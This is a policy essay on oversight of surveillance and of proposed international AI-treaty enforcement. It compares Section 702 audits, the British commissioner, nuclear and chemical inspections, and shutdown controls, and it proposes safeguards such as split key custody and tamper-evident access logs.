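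Searches of the FBI's systems used to include Section 702 data unless the user excluded it. The FBI's first big improvement was to change the software so that users had to ask for the data, and the number of searches of that data fell sharply. In April 2024, Congress made the new default law. It also required a written reason and a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for each search about an American, required the Justice Department to audit each of these searches within 180 days, and banned most searches made only to find evidence of ordinary crimes.

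Searches rose by 34% in 2025, which the ODNI report describes as a slight increase. They were still 94% below their 2022 level, and on this evidence the reforms worked very well.

The count was probably incomplete. In March 2026, the surveillance court objected that analysts had been using filters to retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons or records, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The court still approved another year of collection. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, explains that an analyst could start with a broad search and then narrow the results to one person. The agencies did not log the second step as a search, so the audits and annual figures left it out.

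FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that more than 99% of the bureau's searches now followed the rules. That may be true of the searches it logs, but the number of unlogged searches is not public because the government has not released the ruling. The government missed its own deadline of 13 September to release it, and Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff have demanded an explanation.

### Inspectors general and the oversight board

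Inspectors general are internal watchdogs with a legal right to an agency's files. In early 2016, the NSA's inspector general and compliance staff found that analysts had searched for Americans in a type of data where such searches were forbidden. The NSA did not tell the court about this at a hearing in early October and disclosed it only later that month. The court blamed an institutional "lack of candor" and delayed its approval. In 2017, the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, a practice that had caused much of the problem.

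A court that hears only the government's side can miss serious errors. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four, although they came under another part of the Act, in which judges consider each target. Inspectors general are easier to dismiss than judges, however. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice that the law requires, though the Justice Department's inspector general kept his post.

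The investigation into the September 2001 attacks led to the creation of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. It has five seats and can read classified files, but it can only advise. In 2023, its Democratic majority recommended that officials get court approval before reading the results of searches about Americans.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, two of the board's three Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They declined, and the White House dismissed them and the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. The only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican. She told a conference that the board was continuing with a limited "sub-quorum" workload, according to Privacy Daily's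 *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025).

LeBlanc and Felten sued over their removal. According to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), the law does not expressly stop a president from removing members, but a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that dismissal at will was incompatible with a nonpartisan board of experts. In July, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order. It reasoned that any limit Congress places on the president's power must be explicit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*. The appeals court later put the case on hold when the Supreme Court took up a similar dispute about a trade commissioner (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight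 Board*).

The board continued to publish, and in September 2025 it reported that the intelligence agencies had successfully updated their privacy rules under a 2022 presidential order. This favourable finding may be accurate, but it carries less weight because the president had removed the members most likely to disagree. LeBlanc told Just Security that Europeans were concerned too, because an agreement allowing companies to transfer personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board's independent reporting.

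### Congress and the expiry date

The intelligence committees in Congress receive secret reports on every known breach of the Section 702 rules, but their members often cannot tell the public what they learn. In March 2013, Senator Wyden asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that the NSA was collecting telephone records in bulk, but could not say so. The public learned of it from Snowden three months later.

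The expiry date gives Congress a stronger tool, because it must vote every few years to renew the programme. The 2024 law ran until 20 April 2026. The main dispute was whether officials should need a warrant to search the programme's data for information about an American. A proposal to require one failed in the House in 2024 in a 212–212 tie, and this time Republican leaders blocked a vote on it, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026).

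Their own party then blocked both a five-year and an 18-month renewal. Congress extended the law by ten days, and then by another 45 on 30 April, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports. The House did pass a three-year renewal that included prison terms for deliberate misuse, but it attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, and the Senate voted 52 to 47 against considering the bill. Section 702 lapsed for the first time on 12 June.

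After the law lapsed, collection continued almost as before. The court's March approval is valid for a year, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, according to the Banner and Backbone newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In November, the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected, though he worried that companies might start refusing to help. By the end of the month, Congress still had not renewed the law. Some senators wanted to attach the renewal to a larger, must-pass bill.

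The expiry date gave critics of the programme influence they would not otherwise have had. Banner and Backbone reports that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned the administration to renew the law before the new Congress met, because a version passed in early 2027 would be "very different". According to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, more than two dozen advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to keep any renewal out of the annual defence bill and other must-pass bills before the end of the year. But surveillance would have continued for nine months after its legal authority ran out.

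### The British commissioner

The United Kingdom combines approval and audit in one office. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced three older watchdogs with an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge or former judge, who works with about 15 judicial commissioners and a staff of around 50. They oversee more than 600 public bodies, from the intelligence agencies to local councils.

For the most intrusive powers, the Act requires a "double lock": a minister decides whether to issue a warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. In an emergency, officials may start at once, but the commissioner must decide within three working days. British authorities issued about 3,000 interception warrants in 2016, the last full year under the old system. Judges can read 3,000 warrants individually, but nobody could review 350,000 Section 702 targets that way.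 But some British warrants cover bulk interception, and for these too the judge approves an operation rather than each person whose messages it collects.

The commissioner is harder to dismiss than an American board member. He serves a three-year term, and the prime minister can remove him only if both houses of Parliament agree, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a criminal sentence. But the Home Office, whose minister signs many of the warrants, pays for his staff.

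British law also offers more remedies. The commissioner must tell a person about a serious error that harmed her if telling her is in the public interest. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving that it happened, so the American plaintiffs of 2013 would have got a hearing there.

None of this prevented a long failure at MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. From late 2014, MI5 kept intercepted data on computer systems without adequate controls on who could see it or when staff should delete it. MI5 had recognised serious risks for years before it told the commissioner in early 2019. Meanwhile, ministers and judicial commissioners approved warrants on the assurance that MI5 was handling the data lawfully. After an inspection, the commissioner called the handling "undoubtedly unlawful". In 2023, the tribunal ruled that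 MI5 had broken the law for more than four years but left the warrants in place.

### How much depended on cooperation

The overseers were good at catching misuse that left a record. Justice Department reviewers could find the search for 19,000 donors because the FBI's systems had logged it, and pressure from the court and Congress then greatly reduced such searches. The American rules are much stricter than in 2021, and critics of treaty monitoring should not dismiss this improvement.

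They were much worse at finding what nobody had logged or told them. In 2016, the surveillance court had to wait for the NSA to admit its violations, and the British commissioner waited years for MI5 to do the same. The filters of 2026 are more worrying because the agencies had detailed rules, audits and published statistics by then. Staff could get around all three because the agencies interpreted "search" narrowly. An AI treaty would invite similar disputes. If software inside the sealed facility scanned a conversation and reported only that it was clean, officials might not count that as access to the conversation.

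Some safeguards kept working when the government was hostile to them. Trump could not dismiss the surveillance court's judges, and the Supreme Court ruled against his administration in Chatrie. But he removed most of the oversight board's members within about a week of taking office. The government also missed its deadline for releasing the March ruling and faced no immediate penalty, so members of Congress argued about renewal while the public could not read the most relevant court opinion.

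The owner of a data centre could challenge monitoring more easily than most people affected by Section 702. She would know about an inspection, could demand to see a warrant and could hire a lawyer to contest it. The tenant would not know whether anyone had sampled her conversation, so if the operator did not object on her behalf, probably nobody would.

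## International inspectors and shutdown controls: who holds them to account

A domestic court can decide whether a foreign inspector may enter a data centre, but it has little control over what she does with her notes after she leaves the country. American inspectors general and congressional committees can question American officials but have no authority over the staff of an international body or over a rival government.

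### Immunity, secrecy and the right to complain

Suppose treaty officials interview the doctoral student about her faster training method, their report wrongly links her to a secret project, and she loses her job. She would probably want to sue them, but international officials normally have immunity, which stops national courts from hearing cases against them over their official acts. Without it, a government with a hidden weapons programme could arrest the inspector who found it. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, have had this protection since 1959. The agency's head can waive immunity, and is supposed to if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the agency.

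Immunity can also leave people with no remedy for serious harm. In 2010, United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN refused to hear victims' claims, although a 1946 convention obliges it to provide a way to settle private claims out of court. Victims sued in New York, but American courts held that the UN was immune despite this refusal and dismissed the case.

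Inspectorates also keep their findings secret, mainly to protect the states and companies they inspect. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention sign secrecy agreements that bind them during the job and for five years afterwards. If an inspector leaks a company's formula, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can punish him and, in a serious case, waive his immunity. A special commission hears disputes between the organisation and a member state over leaks. But the convention exempts the organisation from liability for its staff's breaches of confidentiality, so the company could not claim compensation from it.

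Individuals usually have nowhere to complain. Under the MIRI agreement, "any Party" may raise a concern, meaning any member state. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A student who objected to being interviewed could use this procedure only if her government took up her case, and that government might have suggested the interview.

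Courts can sometimes force an international body to give people a hearing. In 2001, the UN Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of financing terrorism, without showing him the evidence. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU could not carry out the freeze unless he had a fair chance to contest it. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to hear requests for removal from its sanctions list, and in 2012 it removed Kadi. An AI treaty would also rely on national authorities to give inspectors access and punish offenders, so courts could put similar pressure on the body enforcing it.

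### How nuclear and chemical inspectors limit what they see

The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol of 1997 lets inspectors look for nuclear work that a state has not declared. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The government may reject individual inspectors in advance and send escorts. It may also ask for managed access, which hides commercial or security secrets as long as inspectors can get credible assurance that nothing illegal is happening.

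The Chemical Weapons Convention gives examples of how to limit what inspectors learn about a site. The owner may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. Inspectors may agree to test a sample only for banned chemicals, which resembles the sealed evaluation of data-centre records. They may also enter a few buildings chosen at random instead of all of them.

These methods would work well for counting chips. An inspector could read serial numbers on a random selection of racks with every screen in the room turned off. But governments negotiate managed access to protect themselves and their industries. If those machines held a hospital's records, the patients would depend on their government to seek the same protection for them.

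The nuclear precedent is weaker for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. As recognised nuclear powers, they accept far less inspection than other states. The American version of the protocol lets the United States exclude any site for national security reasons, and China's version is narrower still. But both countries have accepted chemical inspections on the same terms as everyone else, and the United States had inspectors present while it destroyed its chemical weapons, which it finished doing in 2023.

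If one state suspects another of hiding chemical weapons, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that country. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. However, the accused state can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

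In nearly thirty years, no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal a spy, face a retaliatory demand, or be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The record is poor evidence either that such a power would be abused or that it would catch anyone. The MIRI agreement allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so it evidently assumes that states will behave very differently.

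### Spying through inspections: Iraq and Iran

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. UNSCOM had few experts of its own, so governments lent it theirs and usually kept paying them. It destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons. It also intercepted Iraqi security forces' radio traffic, with equipment and help from Western intelligence services, to learn how Iraq was hiding the rest.

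In January 1999, American officials confirmed to reporters that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams of UNSCOM, the UN commission overseeing Iraq's disarmament. Two months later, Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that American agents had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system and used it to spy on the Iraqi military for years without telling UNSCOM. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that Washington had pressed inspectors for information unrelated to their task, including Saddam Hussein's movements.

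Other parts of the story are still disputed. Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekéus, denied that UNSCOM had been a tool of American intelligence. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for obstructing inspections. Scher and colleagues describe the campaign as aimed at Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction, but the aircraft also hit the security services that protected Saddam. Critics claim that those targets were chosen partly from information gathered in the inspections, but the US government has never confirmed this.

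Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, and no weapons inspectors worked there for almost four years. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own staff. The new body's head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but insisted that his inspectors give them nothing in exchange.

Iran makes a similar accusation against the IAEA, but there is much less public evidence for it. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and the inspectors left.

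Those events are established. Iran also alleges that the agency gave Israel confidential information, including scientists' names, and that its head, Rafael Grossi, helped bring about the attack. Iran's intelligence ministry says captured Israeli documents prove the collusion, but no independent source has confirmed that inspectors passed on the names. Grossi has rejected the charge that his report led to the bombing. Governments do give the agency information, and it has used satellite images and documents from them to investigate Iran.

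A scientist who agreed to an interview under an AI treaty might reasonably worry about both cases. The MIRI agreement would not follow Blix's rule, because its technical body would share everything it learned with Washington and Beijing. Friedman argues that under Plan A, each side would still have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying, even though the plan's supporters describe its verification as "trustless".

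The best protection is probably to limit the information inspectors can take away. Harack thinks states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by building a data centre that both sides had checked and that could test records without revealing them. This would not protect a scientist being interviewed, because an interview has to produce information that a person can understand.

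### Who would decide under the MIRI agreement

The United States and China must both agree before the Executive Council can act, and either can veto what the technical body does. The council appoints the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and council members pay for the regular budget. The parallel draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shares power more widely.

| | MIRI agreement | Parallel draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
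|---|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 states, five of them permanent | 41 elected states |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Both must agree | A majority must agree | Automatic unless three-quarters object |
| Amending the treaty | The council alone | Any member state can block | Any member state can block |

A French scientist would have little protection from this council. France could join the agreement, recommend changes and attend a conference every three years, but the two governments could amend it without French consent. If they agreed to add her field to the restricted list, French voters could not stop them. France could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but would then have to send its larger chip clusters abroad or disable them permanently. Legislators can bargain over Section 702 when it is due to expire, but the MIRI agreement has no expiry date.

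The two main powers, the United States and China, are almost too well protected from each other. If the United States suspected a secret data centre near Chengdu, it would need China's agreement to a challenge inspection. A refusal would be some evidence of a violation, but not proof. China could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, because the draft doesn't exclude an accused state from the vote.

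Washington could then act alone. The draft lets any member state sabotage or bomb AI facilities if it has "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence and the action is necessary and proportionate. The state should normally try sanctions or the UN first, and must publish its reasons. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but if every finding needs consensus, the attacker could veto any finding against itself. Other member states would have promised not to retaliate against a "measured" attack.

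Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power as realistic, because no agreement could work without the two countries, and because a small council can decide quickly. A veto also makes it harder for one power to capture the inspectorate, which happens even in bodies with many members. In 2002, the United States led a campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the chemical weapons organisation, and member states voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. Under the MIRI agreement, China could have used its veto to keep him in office.

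### Plan A and the missing procedure

Plan A describes monitoring in great detail, but gives much less detail on how governments would settle a disagreement. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* illustrates this with an episode from the plan's story. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators consider the method safe, but American regulators want it banned because a model that keeps learning could pick up abilities that nobody has tested. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too.

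The plan describes the general result as a ban on whatever most nations think unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The essay replies that states sign agreements precisely to limit this kind of bargaining, and cites the World Trade Organization's procedure for disputes. It suggests that the plan's omission of such a procedure is probably deliberate. If only two countries vote, nobody can break a tie, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

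Daniel Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had made the best choice. He invited the critic to propose something better, and wrote that even a "relatively structureless" deal would be better than the current situation, because countries would at least see one another's research and have a reason not to defect.

Two historical cases partly support Kokotajlo's view. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limiting missile defences had no judge and relied on a private commission where the two sides talked. In 1983, the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty. The treaty survived the dispute, in which the Soviet Union denied the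 violation for six years before admitting it and taking the radar down.

A radar dispute could wait six years without affecting anyone's daily life, but a dispute over a training method could stop a company's work the same week, and similar disputes might arise every few months. The engineers involved could read the published evidence, which the MIRI agreement does not promise them. They would still have no rule to cite in their defence if the ban resulted from a trade between two presidents.

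### Who could switch off whose machines

A shutdown control lets an authority halt AI chips or a data centre remotely. Plan A relies on a harsher version, mutually assured compute destruction, under which the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI computing capacity but would expect to lose their own in return.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why a plan for peaceful cooperation includes such a threat. By the time a deal broke down, countries would have far more chips to resume the race with. It also points out that companies would have to publish new algorithms, including those that the plan's Consortium of states judged too dangerous to use, so a defector could run the banned methods almost at once. If both sides expected to lose their chips in a breakdown, neither could gain from causing one.

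Each side has to be able to reach the other's machines. Séb Krier mentions data centres in Mongolia and Canada as part of the arrangement. thezvi quotes Kyle Corbitt, who doubts that Canadians would accept Chinese data centres if Canada's appeal was that it is "a soft target for the US."

The notes to the MIRI draft suggest three ways to discourage withdrawal, though the draft itself does not require kill switches. Officials could install devices that let either power permanently disable the other's large clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Or states could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew.

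| Control | Who could use it | Whose machines would stop | Could someone aim it at an opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to pause a training run (MIRI agreement) | The technical body, unless either power vetoes it | One developer's, for that run | Yes |
| Mutual kill switches (option in MIRI's notes) | The United States or China | The other's large clusters, for good | Yes |
| Shared chip licences (option in MIRI's notes) | Any government whose approval the chips need | Those whose licences it refuses | Yes, unless one licence covers every chip |
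| Mutual destruction (Plan A) | The United States or China | The rival's, then probably its own | Only if it could protect its own |

Vitalik Buterin thinks some kinds of pause button concentrate power much more than others, and that many people overlook this. In a post quoted by thezvi, he contrasts a system in which any of two to five actors could cause a "global compute winter" with one in which a few actors could "selectively disenfranchise people they consider baddies" and exempt themselves. He regards the first as a big improvement.

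A shutdown control that can target selected chips is easier to abuse than one that can only stop them all. An official with the selective kind could cut off an opposition newspaper's AI provider and lose almost nothing. She might not even have to use it, because the provider could drop the newspaper after a quiet warning. A control that could only stop every AI chip in the world would be useless to her against a newspaper, because it would also stop the chips used by her own army and tax office.

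Buterin described such a switch in a January 2025 essay. Large AI computers would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so nobody could shut down a single owner's machines. Plan A's version is less secure against selective use because it depends on retaliation. If one country learned to shield its own data centres, it could use the switch against others.

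A switch that stops everyone is still dangerous, because hospitals and power grids may depend on AI by the time governments build it. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance each year of using it wrongly, through error, panic or malice. The chance that at least one of *n* holders does so within ten years is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ⁿ

With two holders, the chance of a mistaken shutdown is about 18%, and with five it is nearly 40%. If two holders had to act together and their mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. But a cheating country that held one of the keys could then block its own shutdown by refusing to turn it. The 1% is invented, but the trade-off holds for any figure.

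The two sides might also lose different amounts in a shutdown. Suppose the American and Chinese economies are the same size, at 100 each, and AI chips produce 30 of the American total and 10 of the Chinese. Afterward, the United States would have 70 and China 90. The essay's reply to Kokotajlo raises this possibility and adds that China might equally fear an unstable American president.

He also thinks the trigger is too vague. No instrument can detect that an AI project is about to run out of control, whereas radar stations can detect nuclear missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other can see them. Governments would rely on experts who often disagree, so each might suspect that the other would use the switch for an unrelated reason.

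A shutdown may not require an accusation. The parallel draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would require owners to power off their chips whenever inspectors decided that current methods could not rule out forbidden use. A university that had obeyed every rule could lose the use of its machines because those methods were inadequate.

### Krier's charge that the system watches the wrong thing

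Krier objects that Plan A's verification is "basically designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse." The same is true of most arms control. An inspector at a missile base has no reason to ask how the government treats its citizens. This does little harm with missiles, because the monitoring equipment cannot read people's messages. Monitoring equipment in an AI data centre might be able to, so a government could comply fully with the treaty and still use the equipment to persecute people.

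*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* relies on publicity to prevent this. At present, the US government can block exports of a company's model without showing the public whether it is more dangerous than a competitor's. Under Plan A, anyone could compare how the two companies had trained their models, so officials would find it harder to bully one of them. This is a fair answer where officials mistreat a company, since the evidence would be public. Publicity wouldn't help the tenant whose landlord problems an official has read about, because nobody would publish a log of such searches.

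Krier also mocks an appendix to the plan that suggests courts as "a 'backstop' of some kind" when regulators do a bad job. He points out that courts already do this through judicial review. The AI Futures Project might reply that it is sensible to keep using it, but the plan's wording is too vague to give the tenant a definite right to a hearing.

One provision of the MIRI agreement partly answers Krier's objection. A state that mistreats a whistleblower or reveals a protected informant's identity violates the treaty, as it would by hiding chips, and the council can respond with sanctions. Drafters could extend the rule to officials who use treaty records for political policing. It is much less certain that another state would risk the whole agreement to defend a foreigner's privacy.

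### What oversight could mean in China

China has a large apparatus for supervising officials. People can sue government agencies under a 1989 law, and a 2021 privacy law covers state bodies as well as companies. The Communist Party also sends central inspectors to check on local governments. This can work well when the leadership wants a rule obeyed. In the 2010s, some local officials protected polluting factories by underreporting emissions, until Beijing sent teams that bypassed them.

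The same method could stop a provincial government from hiding a data centre, if Beijing wanted to keep the treaty, but it offers little protection against Beijing itself. The Party supervises the courts, and in 2017 China's chief justice publicly condemned judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. An intelligence law passed that year requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. If the Ministry of State Security wanted an operator's archive of conversations, no Chinese judge, newspaper or opposition party could stop it.

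A foreign government could still check a good deal. Under a treaty banning medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk from 1988, while Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. The Americans could measure large containers leaving the gate but not enter the factory. They did not need Soviet courts or a free press to tell whether banned missiles were leaving the factory. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre could count chips, examine seals and test whether a training run matched its declaration.

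Inspectors could not tell whether an operator had given the police a copy of its records. The copy could leave through a permitted connection or on a drive, and it would not affect measurements of chip use. Even if inspectors noticed, the draft treaty might not forbid it. They also could not know whether a scientist had spoken freely in an interview, since the draft lets the scientist's own government oversee the interview. A Chinese inspector in the United States would have the same difficulty finding out what American agencies did with operators' records, although American courts and journalists might sometimes discover it.

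Plan A says the public in both countries would see what regulators were doing and why. Krier asks whether its authors know how the Chinese state works. They reply by explaining why China might want a deal, but not how Chinese citizens would use this openness. Publishing training code could still do some good. Researchers abroad could study how a Chinese company had trained its model to handle politics, and a Chinese reader who obtained their findings would learn something her own newspapers might not print.

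Outsiders would learn about abuses of the monitoring mainly from Chinese employees willing to report them. The MIRI agreement promises whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage, but their own government would have to let them leave.

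## Accountability rules for enforcement systems, tested against four abuses

An employee who reports abuse may lose her job or be jailed, so a treaty needs other ways of exposing it. Baker, Kulp and Marks describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. They warn that these methods need safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. The MIRI agreement and Plan A each contain a few safeguards, but neither has a full set.

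The nine rules below are a synthesis and do not come from any single published proposal. The middle column shows what each one borrows.

| Rule | Existing model or proposal | What the synthesis adds |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose fixed in law | The 1998 American law on chemical weapons inspections, which keeps other regulators off the teams | A list of forbidden uses for treaty records |
| Activity data without content | Proposals for chips that report only whether a limit was kept | Content only where inspectors cannot check a rule without it |
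| Split custody | The sealed facility, where each side's computers check the other's | The same principle for stored conversations |
| Tamper-evident access log | Cryptographic commitments in the network-tap design | Automated scans count as access |
| Independent auditor | The British surveillance commissioner | A base outside the treaty body, and direct access to its systems |
| Public statistics | Annual American figures on Section 702 | Counts of people affected, as well as searches |
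| Notice and remedy | The British tribunal that hears complaints without proof of surveillance | Notice by default, with a time limit on secrecy |
| Protected reporting | The MIRI agreement's whistleblower article | Cover for people who report officials |
| Expiry unless a legislature renews | Section 702 | Access to stored records ends on the same day |

### How the rules would work

A purpose clause has to say what officials may not do. The MIRI agreement does this for military force by barring a state that attacks an AI facility from using the attack as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or extracting resources. It has no similar list for the records that inspectors collect. A law could bar officials from using those records in criminal trials, tax cases, immigration decisions or political investigations, and judges could then exclude any evidence derived from the records.

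The most reliable way to protect content is not to collect it. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay by Ammann and Dalrymple for a series on AI policy, proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case. This processor could confirm that a training run had stayed under a limit and reveal nothing else. Ammann and Dalrymple compare it to a car's odometer, which helped buyers trust sellers. An odometer also shows a car's mileage without recording its route.

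The second processor would accept software updates, partly so that regulators could change its rules. A chip that measured the size of a job this year could start checking what the job is about next year. Ammann and Dalrymple want outside researchers to be able to examine the design, but that would help only if every update were public too. Nobody has built the complete system, and the two estimate that a prototype would take three years and about $30 million. Cankaya's blog post *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* favours devices that engineers can add to existing data centres, because neither side would have to trust the other's chips. Those devices could be ready sooner but would handle readable text.

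Split custody matters when a treaty does require operators to store text. In Cankaya's design the operator keeps a readable archive, which its own government could demand. The recording device could instead encrypt everything with a key that nobody holds whole. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 shows how. Suppose the key is 42. Draw a line that starts at 42 and rises by 17 at each step, and give one point on it to each of three holders:

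- a court gets 59, the height after one step
- an auditor gets 76, the height after two
- a body in another country gets 93, the height after three

Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find where it starts. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line from any possible starting point could pass through that holder's point. Real systems use very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic. For routine checks, the holders would release the key only inside the sealed facility, and only for the records in a random sample. The method can't protect live conversations, because the operator's machines have to read a request to answer it.

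Each entry in the access log would include a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering or deleting an old entry would invalidate every later one. If the auditor published the newest fingerprint each day, officials could not change earlier entries without being detected. The fingerprints would not prove that officials had logged every access, which was the weakness in the FBI's logs. Key holders could close much of that gap by refusing to release anything until the request appears in the log. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025), an MIT doctoral thesis, calls the general property verifiability, meaning that an outsider can confirm that an audit trail is accurate and complete even when the underlying data stay private.

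The log should be read by an auditor from outside the treaty's technical body. The MIRI agreement gives that body a legal and compliance division, but the Director-General can disband any division, so the division's staff would be badly placed to investigate him or her. An outside auditor would need a separate budget, permission to test equipment without warning, and the right to publish. The auditor's annual figures should include how many people had their text processed by software or by officials, how many requests the key holders refused, and how many alarms were false.

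Notice is harder to arrange, because a warning can help somebody who really is building a weapon. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticising Plan A, suggests telling users immediately when software keeps a conversation because it touches on something like bioweapons, and deleting the text later if it proves harmless. Honest users would then know their conversations had been kept, but they might stop asking legitimate questions about disease, and terrorists would learn which words to avoid. A judge could let the government delay notice for, say, ninety days at a time, after which the user would be told unless the government gave fresh reasons for secrecy.

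The drafts' whistleblower clauses mostly protect people who report AI developers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty, covers those who report "unlawful or dangerous AI development practices". The MIRI agreement covers those who report violations of the agreement or risks of human extinction. Neither clause would protect an analyst who reported colleagues for reading a politician's chats, unless the treaty made that reading a violation.

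The MIRI agreement has no expiry date, and its review conference every three years can only assess how the agreement is working. Having everything expire on a fixed date would also be dangerous, because a quarrel in one legislature could release both countries from their limits on AI. It would be less risky to let chip counting continue for as long as the treaty did, while any power to open people's conversations lapsed every two or three years. To avoid a repeat of Section 702, where collection continued after the law expired, the key holders would have to stop releasing keys on the day the power lapsed.

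### A government asks to read a journalist's conversations

Suppose a reporter uses a chatbot to sort leaked documents about a defence contract. An official who wants to find her source tells the data-centre operator that her account may be linked to an undeclared AI project.

Split custody is the rule most likely to stop him. The operator could not open the archive for him, so he would have to convince two of the three key holders, and the purpose clause would give them a legal ground to refuse. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* explains why having to convince someone matters. The US government can already compel a company to hand over recorded conversations if it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, and it can lie about its reasons, but it has to lie to somebody. The commenter calls direct access to the hardware "a substantial escalation" because it removes the third party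 officials now have to persuade or deceive.

The protection depends on how independent the holders are. If each had a 10% chance of giving way to improper pressure, and their decisions were unrelated, the chance that at least two of the three gave way would be 2.8%. These figures are illustrative, and the decisions would be related if all three holders answered to the same government. This is why one piece of the key is placed abroad, where it is harder for the official to obtain. That piece is useless on its own.

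The official could also avoid the treaty and send the operator an ordinary subpoena. The purpose clause would have to cover this, because the operator might already have deleted the conversation if the treaty had not made it keep a copy. Split custody would not help the reporter if the official got a court to order live monitoring of her account.

Offering strong protection only to people who ask for it would also not be enough, because a special service for journalists and dissidents would give the government a list of them. The essay compares private AI services to encryption, which gives a kind of herd immunity because officials cannot treat its use as a sign of guilt if many ordinary people use it.

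### Thresholds fall until a home computer counts

MIRI writes that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the registration limit of 16 H100s equals roughly 48 to 160 home computers. Officials would have to halve the limit six to eight times before it covered a single home computer, though each step might look modest. If they cut it to a third each year to keep pace with better algorithms, they would reach that point in about three and a half to four and a half years.

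Expiry and renewal would be the main defence, if the law that the legislature renews states the limit. The law could let officials lower the limit from 16 to 8, for example, but require a vote to go further. It should measure the change from the last figure that legislators approved. Otherwise officials could halve the limit every few months and claim each time to have stayed within their discretion.

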